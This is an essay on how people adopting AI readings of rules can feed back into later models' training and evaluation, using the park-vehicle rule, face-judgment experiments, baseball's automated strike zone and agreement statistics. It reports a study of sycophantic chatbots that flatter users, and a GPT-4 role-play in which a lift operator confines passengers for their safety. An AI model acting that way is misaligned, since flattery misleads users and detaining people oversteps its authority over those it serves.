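# Feedback loops when people adopt AI interpretations of shared rules and concepts

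## What is the loop, and why do rules leave room for it?

People now ask AI systems what rules mean. A tenant might paste a lease clause into a chatbot and ask whether the landlord may keep the deposit, or someone with a new electric scooter might ask whether a local by-law covers it. A common test of such an answer is whether it matches what people would say about the same case. That test works well enough while people form their views without the AI's help. Once some of them adopt the AI's answer, it has changed the views it is tested against. If developers then use those views to train or test the next system, the first system's answers influence the next one, creating a feedback loop.

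How much this loop matters depends on how much rules leave unsettled. A long tradition in the philosophy of law holds that the wording of a rule cannot fix the result in every case. If it could, an AI's interpretation would be right or wrong no matter how often people agreed with it.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that a "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart meant the example to play down legal uncertainty. He thought his opponents, the American legal realists, had spent so long on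 hard appeal cases that they underestimated how many cases are easy. Schauer adds that the example almost certainly came from a 1931 dispute over whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a federal law on stolen vehicles.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps it out. Whoever applies the rule has to ask what it is for, which might be quiet or the safety of people out for a walk.

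Ordinary terms have what philosophers call open texture, meaning that however carefully people define them, cases can arise where it is unclear whether they apply. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, illustrates this with a story about a robot guard. A homeowners' association buys the robot and gives it the rule "No vehicles in the park". The robot snatches a child's plastic toy car and throws it out of the park. A volunteer then narrows the rule to motorized vehicles and tells the robot to deal with violations "in an appropriate manner". When a motorized wheelchair and a loud motorcycle come in, the robot classes both as violations but does nothing because it cannot work out an appropriate response.

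The manufacturer then installs a neural network that has learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled enforcement decisions, and the volunteer adds an exception for vehicles that people need for mobility. These changes help for a while, but then the robot turns away a quiet electric motorcycle, although the association made the rule because of noise, and tries to stop an ambulance on its way to an injured person. It also sends away half of a group of mini-mopeds and ignores the other half, because its confidence that each was a vehicle was 50.01% for some and 49.99% for the rest. The association replaces the ban on vehicles with a ban on motorized devices louder than 75 decibels, with reasonable exceptions. A charity then arrives for its annual picnic on scooters that are just over the limit, at 75.1 decibels.

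Each rewording adds new open-textured terms ("appropriate", "necessary", "reasonable") that also need interpretation. A current chatbot would presumably let the ambulance through without special instruction, but a committee of residents would also disagree about the mopeds and the picnic.

People do divide over such cases, and more than they expect. David Turner put the park rule online as a short game in which players say whether various things break it. The essay *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* reports 9,432 different sets of answers from 36,902 players. The most common set came from 11.7% of players. The next two, at 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only on whether a disused tank in a memorial breaks the rule, a case much like Fuller's truck. Yet the top comment on the technology forum that most players came from called all the answers crystal-clear. Counting whole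 sets makes players look more divided than comparing them question by question would, since one different answer is enough to make two sets differ. But because most players came from one forum, the wider public would probably have agreed even less.

### Why people write such rules anyway

Better drafting helps, but rule-makers often leave language open on purpose. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons. Legislators who disagree can all vote for a text that each reads in their preferred way, and a loose standard can adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. Licato points to a traffic regulation that requires vehicles to keep as far to the right as is "reasonably safe". Nobody could list every situation that counts, but most drivers can follow the rule without such a list.

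AI developers also write rules of the same kind. In constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, developers write principles in ordinary language, and a model uses them to criticise and revise answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments then guide further training. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", a standard that leaves much open to interpretation.

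He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a dialogue in which GPT-4 plays a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger tells the operator that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insist on going to the lobby, the operator shuts the doors and keeps them in the lift for their own safety. Later it lets them out, reasoning that confinement now risks more harm than good. He and colleagues argue that training pipelines for AI models have no check comparable to the precedent and appeals that constrain a judge who reads a statute this freely.

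The text of the law does not settle what makes the lift operator's reading a bad one. (A reading is a judgment about what a rule or concept requires in a given case.) In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) takes one answer from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: a community's ongoing practice fixes what a rule means in a new case. This interpretive practice is how members of the community actually apply the rule, including how they correct one another. On that view, an AI reads a rule well when it reads it as those people would. This standard is also convenient, because users can predict a system that understands ordinary words as they do, and researchers can measure its human-likeness, usually as the rate at which its readings agree with human ones. Licato also wants machines to evaluate arguments about rules in a human-like way, but on his account the correct reading is the one with the best arguments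 behind it, which need not be the most popular.

"As people would" doesn't specify which people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared how eight models, lay people, and legal professionals from elite law schools answered the same questions about contracts. Most of the models answered more like the lay people than the legal professionals. All eight reproduced the lay pattern of judging hidden fees unfair but expecting courts to enforce them. This makes the models more useful for learning how the public understands a contract than for getting a lawyer's view of it.

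The standard also changes over time. Licato requires that people be able to revise a good reading when the accepted meaning of a term shifts. This is sensible, since meanings do shift, but it also means that an AI under this standard must follow changes in human practice, including those the AI itself has caused.

### The four steps

Suppose a town has the park rule, and electric scooters arrive. Of 100 residents, 60 count an e-scooter as a vehicle and 40 do not. The AI says that it is one, and residents begin to ask the AI. The loop then runs as follows:

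1. A model learns from human usage, which includes a great deal of text in which people apply and argue about words like "vehicle".
2. Someone asks about a case, and the model gives a reading.
3. The person takes the reading over. Uptake, in the strict sense, means adopting the AI's reading because the AI gave it, so a resident who already held that view and hears it confirmed does not count.
4. The person's judgment becomes part of the record, perhaps as a warden's decision, a forum post or a survey answer, and from there it enters the test set or the training data for a later model.

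A model's answer can leave out a good deal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that asking ChatGPT about a contested word, as one judge did, assumes there is one correct answer. In the town, when the split is 60–40, the person who asks gets a plain yes unless the AI mentions the split.

Let *a* be the share of the 40 dissenters who ask the AI, and *u* the share of those askers who adopt its answer. If nobody moves the other way, the number of residents who count the scooter as a vehicle becomes 60 + 40 × *a* × *u*. With both shares at one half, that is 70. The AI's agreement with the residents has risen from 60% to 70%, even though the AI has not changed. A developer who now polls the town to build a test set will record 70–30 as the human view.

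When a person adopts a model's reading, the influence runs one way, as it long has with dictionaries and newspapers. The loop closes only when the changed judgments shape or test the next model. This is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence. A short experiment can show one-way influence, but the closed loop runs through successive models and the populations that use them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, note that experiments have already found people's creative work growing more alike when they use the same model, but that nobody has studied what happens when such work becomes training data for the next one.

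A smaller loop can also form within a single conversation, without retraining the model. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes how the model's output changes the way a user frames the next question, which in turn changes the next output. A resident who began by asking whether scooters are allowed may soon be asking about "motorized vehicles", a phrase the chatbot supplied. This could well make the resident more likely to adopt the chatbot's interpretation.

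The loop differs from model collapse, though people easily confuse the two. In model collapse, models train on text that earlier models wrote and gradually lose information about the human original. Developers can respond by keeping data from before the spread of AI, filtering out machine text or commissioning new material from people. The loop that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe runs through people. A resident who learned from a chatbot that e-scooters are vehicles, and who then says so in her own words, has produced human text, so a filter for machine text will not catch it. They cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models in podcasts and academic writing. Some influence therefore seems to pass through people, although adopting a model's vocabulary is very different from letting it make a judgment for you.

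Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno go further and argue that none of the usual remedies can restore the independence of human behaviour, because each assumes that an AI-free human baseline still exists to preserve or sample. This seems too strong for archived data, since judgments that people gave before chatbots existed remain free of chatbot influence. However, archives become outdated. One from 2010, for example, will contain hardly any views on e-scooters.

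If the loop closes, agreement between the AI and the residents stops being independent evidence that the AI reads the rule well, because some residents got their reading from the AI. The range of readings in the town may narrow as dissenters adopt the AI's answer. A validation, which checks whether the AI's readings match those of particular people at a particular time, can also go out of date without anyone noticing.

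### How many people ask

The best figures on chatbot use for legal questions come from a British report, JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The rate was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. In the conversations that participants shared, the most widespread use was asking directly about rights and options. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no lawyer at all. Around 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

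American figures are broader. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people may encounter an AI's interpretation without seeking one. The numbers are much lower for a specific set of rules. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that in October 2026, 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of this group, 40% wanted to know about registration, polling places or voting by mail, which is about 3% of all adults.

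None of these figures measures uptake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where someone builds an AI's answer into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought, and they concede that most existing studies instead record willingness or self-reported use. The British data suggest that people do a fair amount of comparing. Only 6% of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's sample used the chatbot alone, and they drew on 3.7 sources on average, against 1.9 for everyone else. But chatbot users were less likely than others to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), so the other source may often have been a friend or a search engine, and the search engine may have shown its own AI summary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that 22% of people who sought guidance from Claude mentioned turning to other sources of support,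 but the transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

The British rate gives a rough sense of scale for the town. If 16.3% of the 40 dissenters asked the AI and all of them adopted its answer, the count would rise from 60 to between 66 and 67. If only a quarter of those who asked adopted it, the count would stay below 62. If asking became as common as reading AI search summaries is in the United States, the count could rise to at most 84. Surveys of this kind can estimate *a* but don't measure *u*, and JUSTICE has left it to follow-up interviews to find out whether people act on what chatbots tell them.

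## Do people take over a machine's reading of a rule?

To find out whether a machine's answer changed people's minds, a researcher has to know what they thought beforehand. Psychologists have measured such changes in the laboratory, but with judgments much simpler than reading a rule. Outside the laboratory, the best-measured case is probably Major League Baseball, which in 2026 let a camera system overrule its umpires on one of the sport's basic rules. Neither case involves a chatbot interpreting a text, so applying either to the town and its e-scooters requires some care.

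### Learning a machine's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report experiments with 1,401 participants in all. In the main one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small bias that came mostly from the early trials.

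The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". A version trained on the correct labels got 96% right and had almost no bias, so the network was capable of doing better. The problem was that the human answers were inconsistent. People were right only 63% of the time, so the faces alone were a poor guide to people's answers, and the network could improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often.

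Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, each with the same three-point bias towards "sad". The network reproduced the bias without amplifying it when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

This matters for open-textured rules because human labels are least consistent for cases at the edge of a rule. A model trained to match as many of the town's residents as possible will call an e-scooter a vehicle every time, although only 60% of them do. A chatbot can mention that people disagree, but this kind of training doesn't reward it for doing so.

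A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. They first did 150 trials alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 32.7% of the time. People who had no partner but could reconsider their answer switched on about 4% of trials, so most of the switching was a response to the network's answer.

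This is close to *u* in the town example, the share of dissenting askers who adopt the AI's answer. If every dissenter asked and a third adopted the answer, the number of people who count the scooter as a vehicle would rise from 60 to about 73. At the British rate of asking, it would rise to about 62. These figures are very rough, because few people have a settled view about faces they saw for half a second and they lose little by deferring, while a resident who owns an e-scooter has more reason to argue.

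More worryingly, the answers that participants gave before seeing the network's shifted toward "more sad". The share of these initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4% in the sixth and last. Participants had picked up the network's general bias and were applying it to faces before they saw its answers.

The face experiment suggests that developers can't learn what people think independently just by asking them before showing them the AI's answer. An unexposed judgment is one that no AI reading has influenced, on this case or on earlier ones. The initial answers in the last block don't qualify, because the AI's answers on earlier cases had already influenced them.

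### Was it the machine or the label?

Because people also influence each other, Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with humans in place of the network. People who studied the first group's answers did not amplify the bias: they answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original 53%. When a final group was shown these people's answers, they changed their own in only 11.3% of disagreements, and their initial answers showed no detectable drift.

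The network differed from a human partner in two ways: its answers were more biased, and participants knew that they came from an AI. To separate the two effects, the researchers lied to some participants about the source. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed that they came from a person switched in 16.8% of disagreements. Those who saw human answers but believed that they came from an AI switched in 31.8%, almost as often as with the real network. The label therefore accounts for most of the switching. The drift in initial answers also depended on the content of the answers, since it reached about 55% in both mislabelled conditions, compared with 61.4% when the answers came from an AI and were labelled as such.

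Participants had reason to defer to the network. It got 66% of its answers right, compared with 63% for the people whose answers had trained it, and Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational to learn from a source that seems better than you are. But the participants took on its bias along with whatever it did well.

An accurate machine improved people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. Each person worked in turn with three simple programs. One was always correct, another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and the third made random errors. Participants gave their own estimate before each program's answer appeared, so they could not copy it. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points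 to 2.7. Both effects grew with practice in follow-up studies where 50 people used a single program throughout.

Participants also misjudged how much each program had influenced them. They reported that the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, but the effects were equal in size by the researchers' two measures. This is a problem for any survey that asks people whether a chatbot changed their view.

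Making the AI accurate is enough when people judge dots, because the researchers know how many dots moved right. No such count settles whether an e-scooter is a vehicle, so if residents move towards the AI's answer, nobody can score the move as an improvement or a bias without first deciding which reading is correct.

How long the shift lasts is mostly unknown. In the experiments with faces and dots, the machine was present until the end, but a third experiment also tested participants after the AI images were gone. Participants first looked at six people and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then viewed pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Each set of three pictures stayed on screen for a second and a half. When these participants repeated the first task, they chose the white man 38.2% of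 the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect lasted for at least another hundred trials, but Glickman and Sharot leave open whether it would last for days or weeks.

The paper describes a feedback loop, but its experiments cover only one pass through it. Researchers trained a network on human answers, and the network changed other people's answers. They did not then train a second network on the changed answers, which closing the loop would require.

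### From faces to norms

Moral judgments are closer to interpreting a rule. People ask chatbots open-textured questions such as whether they owe a friend an apology. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic answers, which flatter users or take their side. Such answers were common across leading models. They could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and they increased people's trust in the AI.

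A chatbot's verdict can apparently affect how people apply a norm to their own conduct. However, flattery would not produce the shift in the town. A flattering chatbot would tell the 40 dissenters that an e-scooter is not a vehicle and the other 60 that it is, so the split would stay the same and both sides would become more confident. If chatbots behave this way about rules, many users who agree with the AI will already have held that reading, and fewer will have adopted it from the AI than the agreement suggests.

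Chatbots can also change minds when they argue for a position. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled trials by Salvi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models can be at least as persuasive as humans at changing people's stated positions. A tenant who asks what a lease clause means may have no position yet. That could make her easier to influence than someone in a debate, but persuasion trials don't test this.

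Yakura and colleagues (2024) found chatbot vocabulary in podcasts, which is evidence of influence outside the laboratory, but adopting a word is a weaker form of influence than adopting an interpretation. Someone can start saying "delve" without changing any of her opinions, so she has no reason to resist it. She may also have picked up the word from a colleague or been reading from notes that a chatbot drafted.

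Adopting a machine's reading of a rule can affect how people act. A resident who comes to believe that e-scooters are vehicles may tell a neighbour to get off one, or give up riding her own. Picking up general vocabulary such as "delve" does not have this effect. But borrowing a word and borrowing a reading overlap when the word implies a classification, as "motorized vehicles" does for scooters.

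### Three strike zones

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter and over a slab called home plate. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through an imaginary region called the strike zone. If it did, the pitch is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. If it missed, the pitch is called a ball, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. A small change in the zone therefore affects the whole game.

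Until 2026, the written rule defined the strike zone by the batter's body. According to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How*, the wording used since 1996 put the top of the zone midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers as he stood ready to swing, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap.

In practice, according to MLBPA, the players' union, umpires called an oval zone whose size changed with the count of balls and strikes. Verducci, in *Gerrit Cole's ABS Excuse Falls Flat*, adds that the zone used to grow a great deal at three balls and no strikes, and that umpires tended to dismiss slower, spinning pitches at the top of the zone as mistakes. Some umpires also had reputations for favouring pitchers or batters. This was an interpretive practice in the full sense, because the rule umpires applied differed from the written one and decided games.

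The machine uses yet another strike zone. Major League Baseball (MLB) defines it as a flat rectangle, as wide as the plate and standing in the middle of it, with a top and bottom that depend only on the batter's height.

| | Top | Bottom | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule, 1996–2025 | Midway between shoulders and top of trousers | Hollow beneath the kneecap | The space above the plate, set by the batter's stance |
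| Zone that umpires called | Up to 55.6% of the batter's height | Down to 24.2% | Oval, changing with the count |
| Machine's zone, 2026 | 53.5% | 27% | Flat rectangle, 17 inches wide |

For a batter who is six feet tall, the zone umpires called was about 22.6 inches high at its tallest point, and the machine's is about 19.1 inches high. The zones differ less in area than in height, because the machine's rectangle includes corners that the umpires' oval left out.

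Joe Martinez, a league vice president and former pitcher, told AARP that what strike zone the machine should enforce was probably the hardest question in testing the system. The league redrew the zone several times and describes the result as "generally acceptable to players". Newsday (2026) reports that the machine's zone was 19 inches wide in 2022 and that the league later cut it to 17. The league set the top at 51% of the batter's height in 2022 and 2023, then raised it to 53.5% for 2024 after pitchers complained. It lowered the bottom from 28% to 27%. So people's sense of what a strike should be shaped the machine's zone before the machine overruled anyone in a regular major-league game. This is the first part of a closed loop, although officials adjusted a few numbers by hand and no model learned from data.

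### The first season with the machine

Under the 2026 system, a human umpire still calls every pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it wins. Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher (who crouches behind the batter to receive the pitch) may challenge, by tapping his cap or helmet within two seconds. The scoreboard then shows where cameras tracked the pitch, and the machine's call replaces the umpire's. To set the zone, the league measures players without shoes and before noon, because people get shorter as the day goes on.

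Players made 10,557 challenges over the season and won 5,686 of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters won 49%. Verducci (2026), in *Tom Verducci’s 10 Big Takeaways That Define the 2026 MLB Season*, puts the number of overturned calls at 2.3 per game, or less than 1% of pitches.

Walks changed more noticeably. Teams averaged 3.36 per game, up from 3.16 in 2025, according to KSL's *The fast get faster*. This was the highest average for a full-length season since 2009. Strikeouts stayed flat. The increase in walks was larger early on. In May, TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) reported a walk rate a full percentage point above the previous season's, a relative increase of about 12%. By mid-September, Verducci put the increase at 6.7%, so some of the early jump was temporary.

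The overturned calls can't easily explain the extra walks. The success rates for catchers and batters, together with the overall rate of 54%, imply that more than half of the overturned calls favoured the fielding side, changing balls to strikes. Unless batters won their challenges at much more decisive moments, most of the extra walks came from pitches that nobody successfully challenged. Some combination of umpires, pitchers and batters must have done something differently.

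### When the yardstick changes too

It is difficult to check whether umpires moved towards the machine's zone, partly because the people who keep the statistics moved towards it too.

Umpire Scorecards is an independent project that publishes an accuracy rating for every umpire. Before 2026 it measured pitches at the front of the plate and penalised umpires only for near-certain errors, because the edge of the zone was a matter of discretion and there was no agreed truth to measure against. Its *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains why it switched to the machine's zone with no margin for error. The project argues that if the machine can overturn an umpire, the machine's zone is "the operative definition of a strike".

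The argument rests on the machine's authority, not on a claim that it understands strikes better than umpires did. It seems right about how to grade someone whose calls the machine can reverse. But it also reverses the original test used during development, when the machine's zone had to be acceptable to people who already knew what a strike was. Umpires are now graded on how well they match the machine. The equivalent in the town would be to stop polling residents about e-scooters and instead grade their answers against the chatbot's.

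The change affects the scores even if umpires make the same calls. Umpire Scorecards estimates that dropping the margin for error adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches, and that grading umpires from before the change on the new zone would add another 0.5. It has not revised its ratings from before 2026, and concedes that comparisons over time are now difficult.

The league's own figures have a similar break. Baseball Savant (2026), its public statistics site, displays pitches up to 2025 against a zone that depends on the batter's stance, measured at the front of the plate. From 2026 it uses the machine's zone. This may distort some of the season's most quoted numbers. Verducci reports that the share of pitches inside the zone fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, which he takes to mean that pitchers were avoiding it, and that batters swung at 32.9% of pitches outside the zone, up from 31.5%. If these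 figures use the old zone for one year and the new one for the next, a smaller zone would move both in the reported direction even if no player changed his behaviour. Walks are a safer measure because counting them doesn't require deciding where the zone is.

### Did umpires adopt the machine's zone?

The closest available measure of the umpires' own behaviour is how often they call a strike on a borderline pitch. FanSided (2026) reports that these calls fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025, and to 1.5% in the first third of the 2026 season. It concludes that the system changed how umpires work before it could correct them. The timing fits, since the league was testing the machine in the minor leagues throughout those years. But nearly all of the fall came before the machine could overrule a major-league umpire in the regular season, and part of it has another explanation.

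In December 2024 the league and the umpires' union agreed to grade umpires more strictly. Umpires had long had a two-inch buffer at the edge of the strike zone, where a wrong call did not count against them. The new agreement cut it to three-quarters of an inch. Accounts differ on where the old buffer was. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025) places it only outside the zone, while CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025), following The Athletic, places it on both sides of the edge.

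Where the old buffer lay affects what a cautious umpire would do. If it lay only outside the zone, umpires were excused for calling a strike on a near miss but not for calling a ball on a pitch that just caught the edge, so a strike was the safer call when in doubt. A buffer on both sides removes that advantage, and a ball becomes the safer call because most of the pitches that umpires have to judge miss the zone.

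Umpires did shift that way. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that overall accuracy reached a record 92.8% in 2025, even though accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. Umpires were getting more calls right by calling more balls. Their employer had changed how it graded them, which could explain much of the 2025 change without any influence from the machine's reading of the rule.

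One change in 2026 is harder to explain by the grading. Verducci reports that called strikes on slower, spinning pitches at the top of the zone, which umpires used to dismiss, reached their highest level since tracking began. A grading system that favours balls would not produce more strikes there, whereas the machine counts these pitches as strikes if they are inside its rectangle. But pitchers noticed this and threw more of them, so the number of strikes would have risen even if umpires had judged each pitch as before. Umpire Scorecards also mentions early signs that umpires were adjusting to the new zone, but gives no figures.

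Evidence from the minor leagues is a reason for caution about how much umpires learn from the machine. By 2025, umpires in Triple-A, the level just below the majors, had worked with it for several seasons. FanGraphs compared minor-league umpires under the challenge system with major-league umpires who did not yet have it. On pitches within a ball's width of the zone's edge, the minor-league umpires were right 81.6% of the time and the major-league umpires 82.2%. Better umpires tend to get promoted, so this isn't a fair test of the machine's effect. Still, if working with the machine greatly changed umpires' judgment, the difference would probably show up here.

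The full-season figures don't include how often umpires called strikes on identical pitches before and after. That data would help most on this point, and my best guess would be a poor substitute for it.

 A comparison of that kind would need a single fixed zone for both years.

Even a clear shift by umpires would be weak evidence about chatbots. The cameras only measure where a ball went, and officials did all the interpreting earlier, when they chose the percentages. The machine also overrules umpires in front of the crowd, whereas a chatbot only advises, so a tenant can ignore it without being publicly corrected.

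The league also had to rewrite its definition of the strike zone to accommodate the machine, as Brandt (2026) explains in *Players say MLB’s robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*. An umpire who now calls the smaller zone may just be following the new rule, which would not count as uptake. Baseball does show that an institution can adopt a machine's version of a rule as its official one. Once it does, it matters much less whether any individual finds the machine convincing.

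### When people keep their own answer

People often reject what machines tell them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to decades of automation research in which people relied on machines too much in some settings and too little in others. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people can follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

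These findings are compatible if people begin with some trust in a machine and withdraw it once they catch an error. That would make resistance weaker for rules than for forecasts. A wrong weather forecast is obvious by the next day, but a tenant who gives up after being wrongly told that her landlord is allowed to keep the deposit may never learn of the mistake. In a case of open texture, there may be no agreed answer that could expose the mistake.

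Baseball players had plenty of chances to see the machine at work, and most wanted to limit it. In a 2023 survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred human umpires alone, and 16% wanted the machine to call every pitch. Some players don't challenge calls even when it would help them. By Verducci's count, umpires wrongly called 55 strikes against Yandy Díaz of the Tampa Bay Rays in 2026, and he didn't challenge any of them.

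People who often reject a machine's answers may still be influenced by it, though. In the face experiment, participants kept their own answer in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the network, but their initial answers still drifted towards its bias. Counting only how often people switched would have missed that drift.

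## What does agreement with people show once they have seen the AI's answer?

In the town with the park rule, the AI's agreement with residents rose because some of them adopted its answer. A developer who sees only the final score can't distinguish this AI from one that already agreed with most residents before they saw its answer. To do so, the developer needs to know what residents would have said without the AI, which is hard to find out.

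### How researchers score a match

Suppose an AI and a resident each judge whether the same 100 objects are vehicles. Percent agreement is the share of objects on which they give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one answer is much more common. If each said "not a vehicle" for a random 90% of the objects, they would still match on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

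Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). In this example, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people classify political texts. Pairs of them agreed on 90% of texts when asked about commercial issues and on 72% when asked about gun control. But few texts concerned commercial issues, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and alpha was slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41).

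Researchers often use a third measure, F1, when they care about finding the cases that fall under a label. Suppose people call 10 of the 100 objects vehicles, the AI calls 12 of them vehicles, and 8 objects are on both lists. The AI's precision is 8 out of 12, its recall is 8 out of 10, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.73.

All three measures treat a match as informative because the person could have answered differently. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes such statistics as measuring how far independent raters produce similar labels. Percent agreement does not correct for copying. Kappa subtracts only the matches expected by chance if two raters worked independently, so it counts copied answers as real agreement. F1 uses people's labels as the answer key, and if those people saw the AI's labels first, the key partly reflects the AI's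 own answers.

People who judge independently can still agree on a wrong answer. Thomas and colleagues give the example of raters who all take "student engagement" to mean raising hands, so they agree with each other but all miss the quiet students who are paying attention. But when people's judgments aren't independent because they have seen the AI's answer, their agreement with it isn't even good evidence that the AI interprets a concept as people do.

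### How much adoption raises the score

Let *h* be the share of people who would give the AI's answer without any influence from it. In the town this unexposed agreement is 0.6. Now suppose that everyone sees the AI's answer and that a share *u* adopt it, whatever they would have said otherwise. The rest answer as before, and a share *h* of them match the AI anyway. Measured agreement is therefore:

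*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*

With *h* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, agreement rises from 60% to 80%, although the AI has not changed. The formula can also be written as *h* + *u*(1 − *h*), which makes it clear that only the dissenters affect the score. Half of the town's 40 dissenters switch, adding 20 to the original 60. (The earlier example reached only 70 because just half of the dissenters asked the AI.)

The increase in agreement, *u*(1 − *h*), is largest where people disagree with the AI most. If half the raters adopt its answer, agreement might rise from 95% to 97.5% on an easy case, but from 50% to 75% on an evenly split one. So the score is least reliable for the open-textured cases that a developer would most want to check. Adoption also shrinks the measured differences between systems. If one AI has an unexposed agreement of 90% and another of 60%, and half of each one's raters adopt its answers,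 the measured scores are 95% and 80%, which halves the gap from 30 points to 15.

Switching to kappa doesn't help. If people use each label as often as the AI does, chance agreement stays the same and kappa rises by the same formula, with *h* replaced by the kappa for people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

The formula leaves out people who reject an answer because it came from an AI, and it applies one adoption rate to every case, although people probably defer more when they are unsure. If adoption varies between cases, *u* has to be the average rate among dissenters across the whole test. The formula also assumes that the raters saw answers from the AI that the developer is testing.

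A developer who wants to work backwards from a measured score *M* can rearrange it:

*h* = (*M* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

This requires knowing *u*. A score of 80% could mean that unexposed agreement is 80% and nobody adopted the AI's answer, 60% and half of people adopted it, or 50% and six in ten adopted it. Collecting more answers of the same kind makes *M* more precise but doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. An upper limit on *u* would help. If the developer could show that at most a third of people adopt the AI's answer, roughly the rate at which people switched in the face experiment, then unexposed agreement would have to be at least 70%.

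### What happens when annotators see suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment in which 350 crowd workers made 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in which New Yorkers discussed Covid-19 and their vaccination decisions. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or skepticism". Five crowd workers labelled each quote, and a label counted as the crowd's if at least three of them chose it.

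A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another in a list that named AI as the source, and the third saw them already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags" version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and also ran it with a control group on conversations from Boston.

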